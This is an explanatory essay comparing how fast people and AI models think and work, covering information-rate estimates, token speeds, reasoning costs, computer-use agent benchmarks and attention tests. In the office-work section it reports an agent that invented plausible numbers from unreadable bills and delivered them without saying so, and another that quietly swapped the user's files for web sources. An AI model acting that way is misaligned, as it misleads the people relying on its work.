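If speed caused intelligence, making people faster should make them smarter. In *Faster, but not smarter*, Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018) tested this with a double-blind experiment that used nicotine, given through the skin, to speed up people's mental processing. Processing sped up, but mental abilities did not improve. A single experiment with a mild, temporary drug effect can't rule out that lifelong differences in speed matter, but it counts against the simplest version of the processor theory.

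Among 1,176 adults in *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, those with higher general intelligence (g) were faster on simple tasks but slower on difficult ones.

### Does the link hold for machines?

There is little reason to expect the same correlation in AI systems. The processor explanation depends on everyone running the same procedure, but AI models differ in design, training and how much they reason before answering. The same model can also run on slow or fast chips, so its speed can change a great deal while its abilities stay the same.

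The correlation might even be reversed. Larger models are usually more capable, and they produce each token more slowly on the same hardware. Extra reasoning also takes time and often improves the answer, as it did for Grok on the eye-chart test.

Psychologists distinguish between clerical speed, which they measure by how many items a person completes in a fixed time, and elementary cognitive speed, which they measure by the time per response. *Mene Mene Tekel Upharsin* argues that in people the two differ only because of how the tests are given. GPT-5, however, was much faster than people at reading and writing but too slow on the reaction tests. A model's high score on one kind of speed test is therefore weak evidence of its speed on another, and even weaker evidence of its intelligence.

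*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that researchers need separate evidence before assuming that relations between scores hold across families of models. It cites a study that ranked language models by their scores on psychological tests made for people. The ranking did not match how the models behaved on related tasks, and for sexism and racism it was the opposite. The tests did not measure speed, but the mismatch shows that a test designed for people can mislead researchers who give it to a model.

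Some machine abilities rise together. Hendrycks and colleagues mention two studies from 2024 in which many capabilities correlated strongly with the amount of computing used in training. It is still unclear whether speed rises with them. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the total score rose from 27% to 57% while the speed score stayed at 3%, but two models are far too few to estimate a correlation. A proper test would time many models on the same hardware and compare their speeds with their scores on other abilities.

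### How an average can hide a missing ability

Adding up the ten abilities lets a strength in one make up for the absence of another. Suppose one system scores 100% for speed and 0% for storing memories, and a second scores 50% for both. Both average 50%, although the first can't retain anything new. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing memories. They could use what was in their context, but Khoja and Hiscott describe them as starting over with every new session.

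Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with perfect scores for everything except memory storage would reach 90% and still have a kind of amnesia. Khoja forecasts a 50% chance that a company will release a system scoring above 95% by the end of 2028. No system that completely lacks one of the abilities could score that high, but a system that failed four of the ten speed tests still could.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter way to combine the scores. It uses a family of averages, ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p)/n)^(1/p), where s₁ to sₙ are the scores for the n abilities. With p at 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, the nth root of the scores multiplied together, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. Fourati's final score is the average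 over all values of p from −1 to 1. It cuts GPT-4 from 27% to 7% and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. (Hendrycks and colleagues now give GPT-5 57%.)

If GPT-5 became fast enough to pass all ten speed tests, its ordinary average would rise from 58% to 65%, exactly as much as if its memory score had risen from 0% to 70%. On Fourati's measure, the speed gain would raise its score only from 24% to about 27%, while the memory gain would raise it to about 60%.

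However, the measure is very sensitive to scores near zero. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with 0.0001%. Replacing them with 1% instead would raise GPT-5's score from 24% to about 36%, with no change in what it can do. Fourati also applies the geometric mean to the ten speed tests, which cuts GPT-5's speed score from 30% to almost nothing, so a system that passes three of the tests scores almost the same as one that passes none.

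Fourati supports the lower total by noting that 24% is closer than 58% to the scores of two GPT-5 versions, about 10% and 18%, on the abstract reasoning puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. This is weak evidence because percentages from such different tests have no common scale.

Fourati is right that some abilities can't replace others, but the measure treats all ten as equally indispensable. A system with slow reactions can still write a good contract, but one that can't store memories will have trouble with a job that depends on what happened last month, however fast it reads. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting all ten scores along with the total, which is more useful than either average because readers can check the abilities their task needs.

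## Text output rates and the speed of thought

GPT-4 and GPT-5 passed the reading and writing tests in that battery, and the most obvious speed advantage language models have over people is in producing text. A chatbot can fill a page while a person types a sentence. Judging whether it also thinks many times faster requires a measure of how fast people think. The best-known recent attempt at one uses information theory, the mathematics of communication.

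### Ten bits per second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Twenty such questions can pick out one of about a million things (2^20), which is why the game Twenty Questions works. A player who takes a few seconds to think of one of those things makes a 20-bit choice at 10 bits per second or less.

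The main example is a typist copying a manuscript. An expert types 120 words a minute, or two a second, at five characters per word. English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter, so each character carries only about one bit on average. The typist's rate is therefore 2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second. An estimate based on the number of keys on the keyboard would be much higher, but typists rely on the predictability of English and slow down sharply when they copy random letters.

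Other skills show similar rates. Tommy Cherry, who set a record for solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded, looked at the cube for about 5.5 seconds before he put on the blindfold. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so he took in 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion who studied a shuffled pack of cards for 12.74 seconds took in 17.7 bits per second, and another who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in 4.9 bits per second. Professional StarCraft players manage about 10 bits per second. Meister argues in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’* that slow fingers don't seem to explain the limit, because people take in information about as slowly when they only have to look.

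Most of these people are champions. The 168,000 volunteers in a study described by The New York Times (2024) averaged 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits per second by the same formula.

The figure of ten bits per second is also rough. Zheng and Meister list 30 to 50 bits per second for recognising objects and 28 to 45 for reading English. They give 39 for speaking but only 13 for listening. Listeners can keep up with normal speech, so that gap must come largely from different estimates of how much information a word carries.

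Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objects that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He told The New York Times that including them would give a vastly higher rate. Matt Angle calculates a rate for body posture in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. If 14 groups of joints can each take ten positions, and someone records them ten times a second, describing the body's posture takes 14 × log₂(10) × 10, or about 465 bits per second. Angle works for Paradromics, which makes brain implants and would benefit if people needed fast ones.

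Zheng and Meister answer this by counting only differences that matter to the task, so they treat how hard a typist hits a key as noise. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes their rate as how much uncertainty about the outcome a person can eliminate per second. Angle's sum also treats every joint as moving independently and unpredictably, which is the same mistake as counting the keys on the keyboard.

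This answer works for typing but less well for walking on ice, where keeping one's balance is the task. *Let Us Dance Just a Little Bit More* (2011) had already argued that standard laboratory tests of how fast people can make accurate movements underestimate the capacity of the whole body. Zheng and Meister accept that they can't define a rate for dancing.

They do reply to a related objection, that the brain unconsciously stores far more than people can report. They cite an experiment in which kittens grew up seeing only near-vertical stripes. If the kittens' brains adapted perfectly to a 40-degree range of angles instead of the usual 180, they learned log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. But this example is about learning, so it doesn't answer Sauerbrei's point about balance. He accepts the estimate for conscious tasks, which are the relevant ones for a comparison with chatbots.

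A bigger problem for that comparison is that the rate measures people's choices and not the thinking behind them. A chess player who thinks for ten minutes and then picks one of 30 legal moves has produced at most 5 bits, or about 0.008 bits per second, but nobody would conclude that the player was thinking a thousand times more slowly than a typist.

### Words per minute

People talk at about 150 words a minute, and the recommended rate for narrating an instructional presentation in English is 160. Adults usually read books faster, at about 250 words a minute. Zheng and Meister's figures for reading are higher still, at between 340 and 540 words a minute, assuming the typist's five bits per word.

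At three quarters of a word per token, a model that generates 100 tokens per second produces 4,500 words per minute. This is 30 times as fast as speech at 150 words per minute and 18 times as fast as reading at 250. If the model were copying a manuscript, the formula used for typists would put its information rate at 375 bits per second.

A rate of 100 tokens a second is realistic for a leading model. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* timed several models on 400 questions about eye conditions. With one of the prompts, Gemini 3 took a median of 26 seconds and used a median of 2,598 tokens, or about 100 a second. This estimate is rough because the token count includes more than output and the time may include waiting for the server. GPT 5.2 usually answered in about 5 seconds and Claude 4.5 in about 7. The slowest answer from OSS-20b, a small open model, took 462 seconds, and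 its longest used 22,309 tokens. If these were the same answer, the model generated 48 tokens a second, about half Gemini's rate. It took 18 times as long as Gemini's median mainly because it used nearly nine times as many tokens.

Specialised chips can generate text much faster. Gwern Branwen's *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* cites a 2025 example in which Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, generated 1,500 tokens a second on Cerebras chips. That is 67,500 words a minute, or 450 times the speed of speech.

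### What reasoning does to the lead

Suppose a person answers a question in 5 seconds, while a model that generates 100 tokens a second writes 2,000 reasoning tokens before it answers. The reasoning alone takes 20 seconds. The model writes 30 times as fast as people talk, but it takes four times as long as the person to answer. It would have to finish within 500 tokens to match the person's time. At 1,500 tokens a second, the same reasoning would take 1.3 seconds, and the model would answer well before the person.

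An output of two thousand tokens is not unusual. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested models on choosing components for simulations of mechanical systems. Turning on reasoning raised their output from several dozen tokens to a few thousand, and two of the models took more than ten times as long to respond. Reasoning also improved accuracy, making some kinds of error, such as mistakes about inertia, three to five times rarer.

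The delay adds up when a task takes several steps. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* reports that GPT-5 used about 200 to 500 reasoning tokens per decision even at low effort, and that each trial took between 1 and 12 decisions. At 100 tokens a second, generating them would take 2 to 5 seconds per decision and up to a minute for a whole trial.

On tasks that take people minutes, though, a model can reason at length and still finish first. In *Multimodal LLM vs. Human-Measured Features for AI Predictions of Autism*, versions of Gemini analysed home videos for signs of autism. Reasoning made the models three to four times slower. The slowest version, which was also the most accurate, took 61 seconds per video, while human annotators took 5 to 10 minutes.

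### Clock speed is not thinking speed

The boldest claims about machine speed come from comparing hardware. The brain's synapses, the connections between its nerve cells, typically fire 1 to 100 times a second. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models, has a clock that ticks about a billion times a second. Dividing a billion by a hundred suggests that AI thinks ten million times faster than people.

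In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, Ege Erdil (2024) argues that clock speed is a misleading measure of how fast an AI thinks, because a GPU does almost nothing useful in one tick. A neural network mainly multiplies grids of numbers, called matrices. On Nvidia's A100 chip, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks. One large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A typical model has about 100 layers, each of which needs at least two multiplications, one after the other. A token therefore takes about 200 × 100 microseconds, or 20 milliseconds, which allows 50 tokens a second. The chip can handle many users' requests during those 20 milliseconds, but this doesn't speed up any single answer.

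Erdil describes 50 tokens a second as close to human reading speed, but it is about 2,250 words a minute, or nine times the usual rate. The Cerebras example also shows that the limit of 50 came from running one kind of chip economically, not from language models in general. Still, he is right about the main point, since even 1,500 tokens a second is only a few hundred times the speed of speech, far short of ten million times.

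He also argues that systems become slower as they become more general. He estimates that computers are at least ten billion times faster than people at multiplying whole numbers but only about 20 times faster at writing text. GPT-4 takes longer per token than the less capable GPT-3.5. But if speed alone counted, a calculator would think faster than GPT-4, so Erdil also considers the quality of each step and would call GPT-4 a faster thinker than GPT-3.5 on a demanding task.

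The trade-off between speed and ability holds when hardware and methods stay the same, but better chips and training can improve both. A model can also save time by using fewer tokens, as the larger model in *EdgeReasoning* did.

Erdil prefers to compare the total amount of computing. He estimates that the brain performs 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, about as many as Nvidia's H100 chip, and that a leading model uses 10^11 to 10^12 operations to generate a token. A computer as powerful as the brain could therefore generate 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second, so he sees no meaningful sense in which the models of 2024 thought faster than people. One commenter replied that the brain figure describes what it would take to simulate its nerve cells, and that a computer might produce the same thoughts with far fewer operations. This is a good objection, because the number of operations a system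 performs doesn't show how many its thinking needs.

Another commenter proposed comparing people and AI only on problems that both can solve, since one that can't solve a problem is neither faster nor slower at it. By that standard, the commenter judged language models to be 10 to 100 times faster than people, but warned that future systems might become slower than people on hard problems if they had to search for answers. Erdil answered that this shows speed at a particular range of tasks, not faster thinking in general. He is right that the results can't be reduced to one number, but anyone can time people and AI on the same problems, while nobody knows how to measure the speed of thinking in general.

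Chess is a counterexample to the claim that AI has been far faster than people at every task it has managed to do. In 1997, chess programs on ordinary computers could match the best players only if they had far more time to think than their opponents. The programs later became both stronger and faster, so other systems that start out slow may also speed up.

### How much faster models could become

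An engineer who works on AI chips replied to Erdil that a machine could run about a million times faster than the brain if every connection in the network had its own circuit. The engineer estimated that the model behind GPT-3.5 would then need about 310,000 times the silicon of an H100. Someone replied that signals couldn't cross such a large chip fast enough. The engineer suggested spreading the circuits over thousands of smaller chips with optical links between them, but agreed that the silicon would earn more money if many slower systems shared it.

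In the Cerebras example, the model completed its task in 1,500 milliseconds, and Gwern wouldn't be surprised if it were physically possible to cut this to about 10. A virtual-reality headset already draws a new scene every 10 milliseconds on battery power. Gwern lists many ways to save time, including programming languages that need fewer tokens, shorter reasoning, smaller models that learn to imitate larger ones, and chips with the model built into their circuits.

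The 10-millisecond figure is a guess that assumes these speedups can be combined, and nobody has built such a system. Some of them would also make the model less capable. Gwern suggests making up for this by running ten small models in parallel and having another pick the best answer. That works well for programs that a computer can test quickly, but less well for legal advice or a business plan, where it may take longer to judge an answer than to write it.

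Gwern and Erdil disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest, and both can be right. Erdil describes the models and chips of 2024, while Gwern argues that no law of nature stops a human-level AI from thinking much faster than a person.

### Do hard problems cost people and models the same?

The number of reasoning tokens a model uses might be a better measure of thinking than its output rate. A team led by Evelina Fedorenko at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested whether models use the most tokens on the problems that take people longest. The team published the results in *PNAS* in November 2025 as *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*.

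According to the McGovern Institute's *The cost of thinking*, people and reasoning models worked on many problems of the same seven types. The researchers timed the people to the millisecond. For the models, they counted reasoning tokens instead, because processing time depends mostly on the hardware. Arithmetic was the easiest type for both groups, and the ARC challenge was the most demanding. In the ARC challenge, the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another and applies the same change to a new grid.

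*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives the study's correlations for the model DeepSeek-R1. Among problems of the same type, the correlation between tokens and human times averaged 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect match. Squaring this suggests that token counts account for about a third of the variation in human times. Between the averages for the different types, the correlation was 0.97, but with only seven points, a few very easy or very hard types can produce a high correlation even if the match within each type is modest.

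Problem length could also explain part of the match, since people need longer to read a long problem and a model may write more about it. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), a study of choosing the best explanation for something, found a correlation of 0.67 between length alone and human times. After the researchers removed the effect of length, human times still correlated with the number of reasoning tokens from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B.

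The match between a model's token use and the time people take doesn't extend to every task. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) used 50 test items built around made-up words. OpenAI's o4-mini used more tokens on items that took people longer, but the results did not support a general match across reasoning models.

Critics of the MIT study also doubt that token counts measure effort. Vankov and colleagues found that a model wrote long passages even for 2 + 2, which suggests that it writes at length by default. To test this, Hu and Wang compared easier and harder sums, such as adding two numbers and adding three. The harder sums produced more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons, so length seems to track difficulty, even if the model writes more than it needs to.

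Hu and Wang's other test is less informative. They changed the models' reasoning-effort setting, and the match with human times stayed almost the same. But the setting barely changed the number of tokens in arithmetic and had only modest effects elsewhere, so there was little reason to expect the match to change.

Even a close match between people and models wouldn't show that they solve problems in the same way. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) compared the two on dilemmas about which online posts to remove, and it makes this point about its own results. The MIT researchers have defended the narrower claim that both spend more effort on problems that demand more.

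The match also does not show that people and models are equally fast, because a correlation does not depend on the scale of either measure. Suppose three problems take a person 5, 10 and 20 seconds, and a model uses 500, 1,000 and 2,000 tokens on them. The correlation is exactly 1, however fast the model generates tokens. At 100 tokens a second, the model takes as long as the person on every problem. At 1,500 it is 15 times faster, and at 25 it is four times slower.

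## Computer and office tasks timed against people

A model's speed at office work depends only partly on its output speed. To change the line spacing in a document, the model has to find the right menu, click on it, wait for it to open and check the result. Several companies now sell computer-use agents, models with a harness that lets them operate a computer much as a person does. Researchers have timed agents and people from the instruction to the end of the task. In 2025 people were much faster, but by September 2026 the fastest agents seemed to have caught up.

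### How OSWorld works

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the best-known test of these agents, contains 369 tasks in ordinary programs such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite and the image editor GIMP. Each task runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that researchers can reset after every attempt. The agent receives a screenshot and an instruction, such as to remove the subtitles from a video and save them in a separate file. It replies with a few lines of code that move the mouse, click or type. The virtual machine runs the code and sends back a new screenshot.

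This continues until the agent declares the task finished or impossible, or runs out of steps. A script then checks the result, for example by looking for cookies that the agent should have deleted. Thirty of the tasks are impossible because they require features the software doesn't have, and an agent passes these if it recognises that they are impossible.

Xie and colleagues also gave the tasks to computer science students, who had basic computer skills but hadn't seen the tasks or used the programs before. The students completed 72.36% of the tasks correctly and took a median of 111.94 seconds per task, although many took 900 seconds or more. The best AI system of the time completed 12.24%.

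The students did much worse on long tasks. They succeeded on 84.91% of those that took them up to a minute, 81.08% of those that took one to three minutes and 49.57% of those that took longer. The recorded times evidently cover failed attempts too, since these groups include tasks that the students got wrong.

### Agents in 2025

*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) found that agents could spend tens of minutes on tasks that take people only a few. The researchers timed two leading open-source agents, Agent S2 and GTA1, on 39 OSWorld tasks. In their example, an agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs. They estimated that a person with basic computer experience would need less than 30 seconds, but they didn't time anyone.

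The agents spent nearly all their time calling large models. Agent S2 spent 87% of its time calling one to plan each step and again to review the result, and less than 2% clicking and typing. It took 50 steps and more than 40 minutes to create a user account with restricted access, or about 48 seconds a step. Late steps could take three times as long as early ones, because the agent sent the model the whole history of the task each time, and that history grew with every step.

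Some steps were also wasted. When GTA1 had to make Bing the default search engine, it planned the correct action but kept clicking in the wrong place. One loop lasted 18 steps and 27 minutes, and the agent eventually ran out of steps.

Two graduate students worked out the fewest steps a person would need for each of the 369 tasks. Abhyankar and colleagues conclude that even the best agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. This probably overstates the waste on tasks the agents completed. The figure of 2.7 comes from dividing the best agent's success rate, 41.4%, by its efficiency score, 15.6%, and the efficiency score includes a penalty for steps spent on failed attempts. If those attempts used half the allowed steps on average, the penalty alone would halve the score, and the agent would have needed only about 1.3 times the minimum on the tasks it completed. The students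 listed steps without timing them, so their counts don't measure how much slower the agents were than people.

### Timing the agents of 2026

*cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 combinations of model, harness and reasoning effort on identical virtual machines. Two of its authors, Aggarwal and Welleck, also built the live games in *Gym-Anything-RT*.

Timing starts when the agent receives the instruction and stops when it finishes or reaches a limit. The measured time therefore includes calls to the model, delays on the provider's servers and the computer's response to each action. It excludes preparing the virtual machine, starting the agent and checking the result. The averages include failed attempts.

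Running all 369 OSWorld tasks is slow and expensive, so Aggarwal and colleagues used 50. They first removed 74 tasks that depended on live websites, which can change or block automated visitors. They then chose 50 of the remaining 295 on which nine AI configurations had nearly the same pattern of scores as on the full set. To test the method, they left out each configuration in turn, repeated the selection, and used the chosen tasks to estimate that configuration's results on all 295. The average error was 2.2 percentage points in the score and 31 seconds in the mean time. An error of 31 seconds is large for agents that need about 90, although several of the nine were much slower. The 50 tasks also seem slightly quicker than average, since they make up 16.9% of the 295 but took only 15.1% of the total time.

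Over five runs, GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort averaged a score of 90.8% and a time of 89.5 seconds per task. The mean time per run ranged from 86 to 92 seconds. The score includes partial credit; Astra fully completed 87.2% of tasks. It completed 42 of the 50 tasks in every run and never completed six of them.

Claude Opus 5 at low effort was about as fast, scoring 87.6% in 86 seconds. Kimi K3, an open model, scored 89.6% at its maximum effort but took 444 seconds.

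### Is Astra faster than the students?

| | Human reference | GPT-6 Astra, low effort |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | All 369 | 50 chosen from 295 |
| Participants | Computer science students new to the software | One model, five runs |
| Success | 72.36% | 87.2%, or 90.8% with partial credit |
| Time per task | Median of 111.94 seconds | Mean of 89.5 seconds |

Astra appears to be 20% faster than people and more accurate, though this compares its mean time with the human median. Aggarwal and colleagues address this with a chart of median times, on which dotted lines mark the human score and median, but they don't list the numbers. Astra's median is probably below its mean of 89.5 seconds, because a few very long tasks can raise a mean a great deal. Comparing medians would then make its lead larger.

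The students' mean time was almost certainly higher than Astra's. About 30% of the tasks took the students more than 180 seconds, another 20% took between 112 and 180, and another 20% between 60 and 112. Even if they had finished all the others instantly, their mean would be at least 0.3 × 180 + 0.2 × 112 + 0.2 × 60, or about 88 seconds. If one task in 20 took 900 seconds, that minimum would rise to about 124 seconds.

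The difference in tasks is harder to correct for. Aggarwal and colleagues chose the 50 tasks to represent AI systems' scores, so they may not represent how long people take. The students' median on those 50 could be well above or below 112 seconds.

The students were also at a disadvantage because they didn't know the programs. They must have spent some of their time looking for menus that a daily LibreOffice user would find at once. Astra, however, may have seen some of the solutions in training, because many OSWorld tasks come from public forums and tutorials that explain how to do them.

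Astra was therefore probably faster than students who were new to the software, and it completed more of the tasks. That doesn't show it is faster than an experienced office worker. A better test would give the same 50 tasks to people who know the programs and time them the same way.

### Why fewer steps save time

Astra at low effort wrote an average of 1,579 tokens per task, which would take about 16 seconds at 100 tokens a second. But the agent's share of the task time was 76 seconds, or 21 tokens a second. That share also includes sending requests, processing screenshots and running the harness. An agent repeats much of this at every step, so taking fewer steps can often save more time than writing faster.

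More reasoning can shorten a task by reducing the number of model calls it takes. When Aggarwal and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Gemini 3 Flash Preview from low to medium, its mean time fell from 492 to 268 seconds and its score rose from 33.6% to 57.6%. The model wrote more than twice as many tokens, but it made fewer calls per task (32.5, down from 56), and the time per call hardly changed, at a little over eight seconds. At low effort, it had often repeated actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter text in a spreadsheet with key combinations instead of typing it.

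The benefit of extra reasoning has limits. At high effort, the same model took 337 seconds and scored only two points more than at medium. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a newer model, scored 91.6% at both low and medium effort, but took 127 seconds at low and 250 at medium.

In standard test software, two to three seconds pass between an action and the next screenshot, mostly because of a fixed two-second pause. Aggarwal and colleagues built a version that returns the screenshot in less than 30 milliseconds. For Astra at low effort, the faster version cut the computer's processing time from 12.7 to 0.3 seconds per task. Yet the mean task time rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds, and the score stayed almost the same.

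The screenshots now came so quickly that they could miss the result of an action. When Astra opened the "Save As" window, for example, the first screenshot didn't show it, so Astra saw it only after requesting another 5.8 seconds later. A person would have seen the window appear. The number of steps per task rose from 5.9 to 8.2, which added about 18 seconds of agent time, and Astra also spent 3.6 seconds more on deliberate waits. This added time outweighed the 12 seconds saved.

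Aggarwal and colleagues think this happens because the models haven't been trained on computers that respond at such different speeds. If so, training could help, as it did in Schneider and colleagues' experiments with *Snake*.

Agents can also save steps by giving several actions in one response, such as clicking on a field, typing a name and pressing Enter. Abhyankar and colleagues suggested this in 2025. They found that the average task in LibreOffice's spreadsheet program needed at least 13.2 actions, but a person could group these so that only 4.5 looks at the screen were needed.

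To test the effect of grouping actions, Aggarwal and colleagues made Astra, at very high effort, look at a new screenshot after every action. Its score stayed at 91.6%, but its time rose from 127 to 183 seconds. Results were mixed for Kimi K3, which became faster at maximum effort when it could group its tool calls, but slower and less accurate at high effort.

A well-chosen action can save even more time. Astra took 97 seconds to clean up a column of film titles when it entered formulas row by row. In another run, it selected the whole column, entered a single formula and finished in 40 seconds. Experienced spreadsheet users save time the same way, which is another reason students new to the program are a weak baseline.

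### Longer tasks

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) contains 108 much longer tasks. In one, the agent must file an expense claim by following a PDF guide, finding the correct amount among messy receipts, and tracing the order through email and a bank account. A new email changes the task partway through, and the agent has to ask the user about an inconsistency before submitting the claim.

The median task in *OSWorld 2.0* takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as in the first OSWorld. This human baseline deserves more caution than the first because *OSWorld 2.0* describes its figure of 69.6% of tasks taking more than an hour as an estimate. Estimates can be far off, as they were in *APEX-Agents*.

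In June 2026, the best agent on these tasks, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 54.8% with partial credit but fully completed only 20.6% of them. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, the agents forgot instructions, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped final checks. They rarely had trouble with clicking or coding. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes.

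Aggarwal and colleagues later used 52 of the tasks. Astra at high effort scored 75.0% in a mean of 914 seconds, or about 15 minutes. Compared with the human median of 1.6 hours, this suggests that Astra was about six times as fast as a person. But this again compares a human median with a machine mean, on a different set of tasks. The 75.0% also includes partial credit, and someone would still have to find and correct the errors in a partly correct expense claim.

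Slower models had no such lead. At maximum effort, Kimi K3 took 80 minutes per task, not much less than the human median, and scored 28.5%.

These longer tasks also show how counting only successes can change a comparison. Aggarwal and colleagues looked at five tasks that Gemini 3.8 Flash completed fully at low, medium and high effort. High effort took 3,025 seconds on average and low effort 1,291, so more reasoning clearly wasted time on these tasks. The comparison leaves out tasks on which low effort failed, where more reasoning might have prevented a long series of mistakes.

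### Office work across occupations

A similar restriction applies to a widely quoted figure about office work from *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025), which compared people and agents on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. For each task, the researchers hired three people with relevant professional experience through the freelancing website Upwork. They also ran four agents: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of the open-source agent OpenHands, one using GPT-4o and the other Claude Sonnet 4.

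The agents took 88.6% less time than the people overall, and 88.3% less on tasks that both completed successfully. On those tasks, an agent would need about seven minutes for work that takes a person an hour.

The agents also took 96.6% fewer actions than people overall, and 96.4% fewer on tasks where both succeeded. These figures are weaker evidence of efficiency because, as in StarCraft, they depend on what counts as an action. One action could be typing a short phrase for a person but writing a whole file for an agent. The agents wrote programs for nearly everything, even visual work such as designing a logo, while people used a variety of programs with menus and buttons.

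Agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's, and some of their failures were hard to notice. One agent had to copy amounts from scanned bills into a spreadsheet. When it couldn't read the bills, it made up plausible numbers and delivered the spreadsheet without saying so. Another had trouble reading the company reports a user had supplied, so it searched the web and used other files.

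People sometimes did more than the task required, and comparing completion times does not account for the extra work. Two of the three freelancers who designed a company web page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, while all the agents designed theirs only for laptops.

Wang and colleagues let the people in the study use any tools they liked, and about a quarter of their workflows included AI. Compared with people who used no AI, those who used it for particular steps were 24.3% faster. Those who relied on it for the whole task were 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and correct its work. They may also have been less skilled to begin with.

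### What joint successes leave out

Wang and colleagues looked at joint successes separately, since an agent that gives up after two minutes would otherwise count as fast. The result was almost the same, so early failures don't explain the agents' speed.

But the tasks that both agents and people completed are not a fair sample of office work. They overrepresent tasks that suit the agents, which did best when a program could do the work and worst when they had to read images or judge a design. Comparing only these tasks also leaves out any that an agent completed and a person didn't, so it can hide advantages on either side.

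Someone who gives an agent a task doesn't know beforehand whether it will succeed. If the agent fails, the person has lost the time spent checking its work and may still have to do the task. Let A be the agent's time, C the time to check its result, H the time a person needs for the task and p the agent's chance of success. If the person checks every result and redoes the failures from scratch, the average time is A + C + (1 − p) × H.

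Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes. An agent takes seven minutes and succeeds half the time, and checking its work takes ten minutes. The person must redo the task half the time, which adds an average of 30 minutes, so the total averages 47 minutes. This saves 22%, far less than the 88% saved if the agent always succeeded and needed no checking. If checking takes 25 minutes, the average rises to 62 minutes, and the person would be faster without the agent. These numbers are only illustrative. The formula is optimistic in one respect, because it assumes that the person catches every error, and numbers that an agent has made up are easy to miss in a tidy spreadsheet.

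Dividing the work between a person and an agent may save more time. Manus failed a data analysis task because it couldn't find the right files. When a person collected the files first, Manus completed the analysis correctly, and Wang and colleagues report that this was 68.7% faster than a person working alone. It was a single demonstration, though, and the researchers already knew which step the agent couldn't do.

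## Distraction by irrelevant text

Agents in *OSWorld 2.0* had to file an expense claim from messy receipts, which takes selective attention. Psychologists have standard tests of how well people ignore irrelevant information, and researchers have adapted some for language models. Other researchers have added irrelevant sentences to arithmetic problems to see whether models still solve them. Most of these studies counted errors but didn't time the models, and hardly any gave people the same version of the test.

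### The Stroop and flanker tasks

In the Stroop task, a person who sees the word "red" in green ink has to say "green". Most adults read automatically, so the word interferes with naming the colour. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) recounts that in the original experiment from the 1930s, people took 110.3 seconds to name the ink colours of 100 such words but 63.3 seconds for 100 plain squares. The conflict slowed them by about half a second per word. When they read the words instead, the ink colours made no difference. Children who can't read yet show little interference, so the delay seems to come from practice at reading.

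*Pulse Focus* (2026) analyses more recent data from 466 healthy adults, who did the task once online and twice in a laboratory. Conflict between word and colour mainly slowed them down, by 114 milliseconds on average, an effect size of 1.34 standard deviations. Psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. The effect on accuracy was only 0.45, because healthy adults get more than 95% of the answers right.

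In the flanker task, a person sees a row of letters and presses one key if the middle letter is X or C and another if it is B or V. In XXCXX, all the letters are assigned to the same key, but in BBCBB the outer letters are assigned to the wrong one. Heitz and Engle's middle-letter experiment was a version of this task. In both the Stroop and the flanker task, researchers measure distraction by how much slower or less accurate people are when the two signals conflict than when they agree. *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025) calls this difference the congruency effect.

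### Giving the tests to language models

*Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) tested language models on 32 rows of letters like these, each five to eleven letters long. The models were nearly perfect when the letters agreed and 40% to 60% accurate when they conflicted, well below human baselines. Guessing between two keys would give 50%. A model that always followed the outer letters would have scored close to zero, so the models were distracted only some of the time. People usually answer in 300 to 500 milliseconds because experimenters tell them to hurry, but they were still more accurate.

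Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, ran a much larger comparison, testing 54 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. For the Stroop task, they replaced the coloured ink with a written colour label and told the models to name the label and ignore the word. They took the human results from an earlier study of about 520 people.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when word and colour agree | 97.6% | 92.6% |
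| Accuracy when they conflict | 92.5% | 55.5% |
| Conflicting items answered with the word itself | 4.2% | 37.6% |

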